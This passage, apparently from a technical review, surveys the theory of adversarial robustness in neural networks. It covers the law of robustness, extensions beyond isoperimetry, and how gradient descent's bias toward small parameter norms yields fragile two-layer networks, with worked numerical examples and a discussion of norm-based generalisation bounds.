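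The bound can fail when the size of the weights is not limited. Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with very large weights that fit the data more smoothly than the bound allows for their number of parameters. This gives some theoretical support to Liang and Huang's suggestion that limiting norms can exclude smoother networks, though nobody has shown that training finds networks like the ones in the construction.

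By contrast, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, July 2026 preprint) proves that the law holds for two-layer ReLU networks with weights of any size, up to one logarithmic factor. The proof assumes that the inputs are Gaussian or spread evenly over a sphere in at least three dimensions.

His proof contains a partial converse to the usual bound on L. First merge or remove redundant units, so that the network becomes a linear function plus a sum of terms

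α · ReLU(u · x − t)

where every u has length 1 and no two units switch on at the same boundary. At a typical point on one unit's boundary, no other unit switches, so crossing it changes the slope by exactly α. All slopes lie between −L and L, and therefore |α| can't exceed 2L. For |x|, merging the two units gives 2 · ReLU(x) − x, so α is 2 and L is 1, which is the extreme case.

In a two-layer network, a large coefficient that remains after this simplification forces a steep slope somewhere. Large raw layer norms don't necessarily imply a steep slope, because redundant units can inflate them and many small coefficients can add up to a large norm. The result also doesn't show that the steep slope is near any data point.

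### Other kinds of data

Isoperimetry is hard to check for photographs, so several papers weaken this assumption. Peter shows that a slower, exponential rate of concentration gives the same lower bound if n is large enough compared with p. For mixtures, he replaces the worst component's constant c with the average over the components. He also extends the law to networks with several outputs and to sequentially dependent examples.

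*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption for inputs in a bounded region. According to Peter's summary, L must then be at least of order τ · √(n/p) for networks with bounded weights, and at least of order τ · n^(1/d) for any function. For images, both bounds are much weaker than the original law's. For ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, with τ set to 1 and constants ignored, √(n/p) is 0.07 and n^(1/d) is 1.004. A billion images would raise n^(1/d) only to 1.007. Most of the original law's strength in high dimensions therefore comes from isoperimetry.

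### From the law to robust test error

The law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, but researchers usually want low error on new inputs under attack. Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between these three quantities "a fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies it for squared error.

They first show that fitting noise smoothly creates a gap between robust training error and robust test error. Within an attack radius ε, the output moves by at most Lε, so the robust training error is at most

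(√(ordinary training error) + Lε)²

The robust test error is at least σ², because no predictor can do better on noisy labels even without an attack. For example, suppose σ² is 0.25, the network fits its training labels exactly, and Lε is 0.1. The small Lipschitz constant keeps the network's outputs close to the noisy training labels under attack, so the robust training error is at most 0.01, but the robust test error is still at least 0.25.

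More and colleagues then bound how large such a gap can be for functions with a given L. Together, the two bounds imply that L must be at least of order n^(1/d), as in the earlier result without isoperimetry. Using robust error instead of ordinary error doesn't change this order.

They also prove a "local" version, which covers only functions whose squared robust loss averages at most r. Its lower bound on L depends on the attack radius. They conclude that, for functions with low error, the order of the Lipschitz constant changes with the radius.

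The proof does not fully support this conclusion. An attack never lowers the loss, so a function that meets the condition at a positive radius also meets it at radius zero. The theorem for radius zero therefore applies too, and it gives a larger lower bound, of order n^(1/d) when n is large. The bound for a positive radius is weaker because the gap argument fails once Lε is too large, not because smoother functions can then fit the noise.

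### Small parameter norms and fragile networks

Gradient descent is itself biased toward certain networks among those that fit the data. For two-layer ReLU networks with the logistic loss, theorists understand this bias well enough to prove that training can produce a non-robust network.

The starting point is a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Write θ for the list of all the network's weights and biases. Once the loss is low enough for the network to classify every training example correctly, θ converges in direction to a stationary point of this problem:

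minimise ½‖θ‖², with a margin of at least 1 on every training example

A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be one. Training favours a small parameter norm *relative to the margins*, but the norm itself grows without limit as training continues, because larger outputs keep lowering the loss.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, consider n training examples of length √d that are nearly at right angles to one another. Each class must contain at least a fixed share of the examples, and n can be at most

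(d + 1) / (3 · (largest absolute inner product + 1))

A network with at least n hidden units can provably classify all the examples correctly and withstand any perturbation shorter than a fixed fraction of √d. But at every stationary point, however wide the network is, a perturbation of order √(d/n) flips the prediction for each example. The same vector works for every example, with its sign reversed for one class, and it depends only on the training data.

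A hypothetical dataset with d = 3,000 and n = 1,000 shows why a small parameter norm can lead to fragility. The examples are exactly orthogonal to one another, with 500 in each class. Each has length 55, and any two are 77 apart.

One network uses two hidden units. The first unit's weights are the sum of all the positive examples divided by d, and the second's are the sum of all the negative examples divided by d. The output is the first unit minus the second. The other network follows Vardi and colleagues' robust construction and gives every example its own unit, ReLU(2xⱼ · x/d − 1), which is active only near xⱼ. Both networks output exactly 1 on positive examples and −1 on negative ones:

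| | Two units | One unit per example |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights and biases | 2.3 | 2,001 |
| Product of spectral norms | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Global Lipschitz constant | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Local constant around the examples | 0.58 | 0.037 |
| Perturbation needed to flip a prediction | 1.7 | more than 27 |

The two-unit network has small weights because all the examples of a class share them. An attacker can exploit this by moving an example slightly towards all 500 examples of the other class at once, and away from those of its own class by the same amount. These movements add up in the output, although the whole perturbation has a length of only 1.7. In the other network, each movement is too small to activate a new unit. The two-unit network is a simplified illustration and not an exact stationary point, but Vardi and colleagues prove that trained networks have the same weakness.

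The robust network has a larger global Lipschitz constant and a larger product of spectral norms than the fragile one, although their margins on the training examples are identical. A certificate based on the global constant would guarantee a radius of 1.7 for the fragile network and 0.87 for the robust one, which ranks them in the wrong order.

### Parameter norm and operator norm

The table also shows why these theorems aren't results about layer norms. The parameter norm ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared weights and biases, while a layer's spectral norm is the most its weight matrix can stretch a unit vector. No layer's spectral norm can exceed ‖θ‖, so a small parameter norm forces small spectral norms, but the reverse isn't true. A 1,000×1,000 identity matrix has a spectral norm of 1, but its squared weights add up to 1,000, so ‖θ‖ is at least 31.6.

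In the example, a preference for small parameter norms strongly favours the fragile network, whose sum of squared parameters is nearly 900 times smaller. A limit of 1.2 on the product of spectral norms would allow both networks. The theorems are therefore evidence that small *parameter* norms don't produce robustness, but they don't show that limiting operator norms makes a network fragile.

This mechanism might help explain why weight decay, which penalises the same sum of squares, reduced robustness in Liang and Huang's ordinary training. However, the theorems don't cover their networks, which were much deeper and used batch normalisation. The theorems also don't cover adversarial training, which trains a network to classify perturbed inputs correctly as well as the original ones.

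### Fragile on new data too

Vardi and colleagues' theorem covers only attacks on training examples, and only datasets with fewer examples than input dimensions. In their experiments, the same kind of perturbation also flipped almost all the labels in much larger datasets. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions from the theory by assuming that the data form clusters.

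Their data come from k Gaussian clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other, and the points spread around them with standard deviation s in every direction. With a little more than k training examples, up to logarithmic factors, gradient flow finds a network that classifies new data accurately, even if the network has far more parameters than training examples. But a perturbation much shorter than √d flips this network's predictions on new examples, while another two-layer network withstands perturbations of order √d. Overparameterisation, which the law of robustness requires for a smooth fit to noise, doesn't prevent this vulnerability.

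The conditions are strict for inputs the size of real images. With 3,072 dimensions and centres exactly at right angles, they allow at most nine clusters if s = 1/√d, and not even two if s = 1. Frei and colleagues defend separated clusters as a natural test case, because if the classes were close together, no robust network would exist and one couldn't attribute the lack of robustness to the training method.

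### Generalisation bounds that favour small norms

Another body of theory seems to support small norms more directly. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. For robust error, a typical bound has the form

robust test error ≤ robust training error + 2 · complexity + a term that shrinks as n grows

The complexity here is Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the best function in the family can match random signs assigned to the training examples. A family that can match them well can also memorise noise.

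More and colleagues show that attacks raise this complexity by a limited amount. For each input, the worst squared error in the ball comes from either the highest or the lowest output there. As the input moves, these two extremes change no faster than the original function, so both have Lipschitz constants of at most L. It follows that the complexity of the robust loss is at most 8 times that of the functions with constant L, whatever the attack radius. In d dimensions it is at most of order

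(1 + LD) · n^(−1/d) + √(r/n)

where D is the diameter of the input region and r again limits the average squared robust loss. A smaller L gives a better guarantee.

This guarantee is useless in practice for images, because with 3,072 dimensions, halving the factor n^(−1/d) takes about 10⁹²⁵ times as many examples. Bounds for specific networks depend less strongly on dimension. Peter cites a 2024 result by Xiao and colleagues that the complexity of deep networks under attack satisfies the best known bound for ordinary error, which Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2017. That bound grows with the product of the layers' spectral norms.

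A training method that lowers the product therefore improves the guarantee if it leaves the training error and margins unchanged. But the bound is an upper limit on the test error, and the network with the lower bound may not have the lower test error. Suppose one network has a robust training error of 0.1 and a complexity term of 5, and another has 0.3 and 0.4. Their bounds are 5.1 and 0.7, but the first may still have the lower test error. If errors can't exceed 1, a bound of 5.1 gives no information.

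Proving that robust networks need small norms would require a *lower* bound on test error that rises with the norms. No such bound can hold for all networks, because adding units that don't affect the output can raise the norms without changing the test error.

Small norms could still be a good predictor in practice if training rarely produced such exceptions, but the evidence on ordinary test error is discouraging. Von Berg and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison of more than forty complexity measures, in which many norm-based measures failed to track generalisation and often correlated with it in the wrong direction. In their own experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance to the decision boundary increased with both network width and test accuracy, while norm-based measures were largely uninformative.
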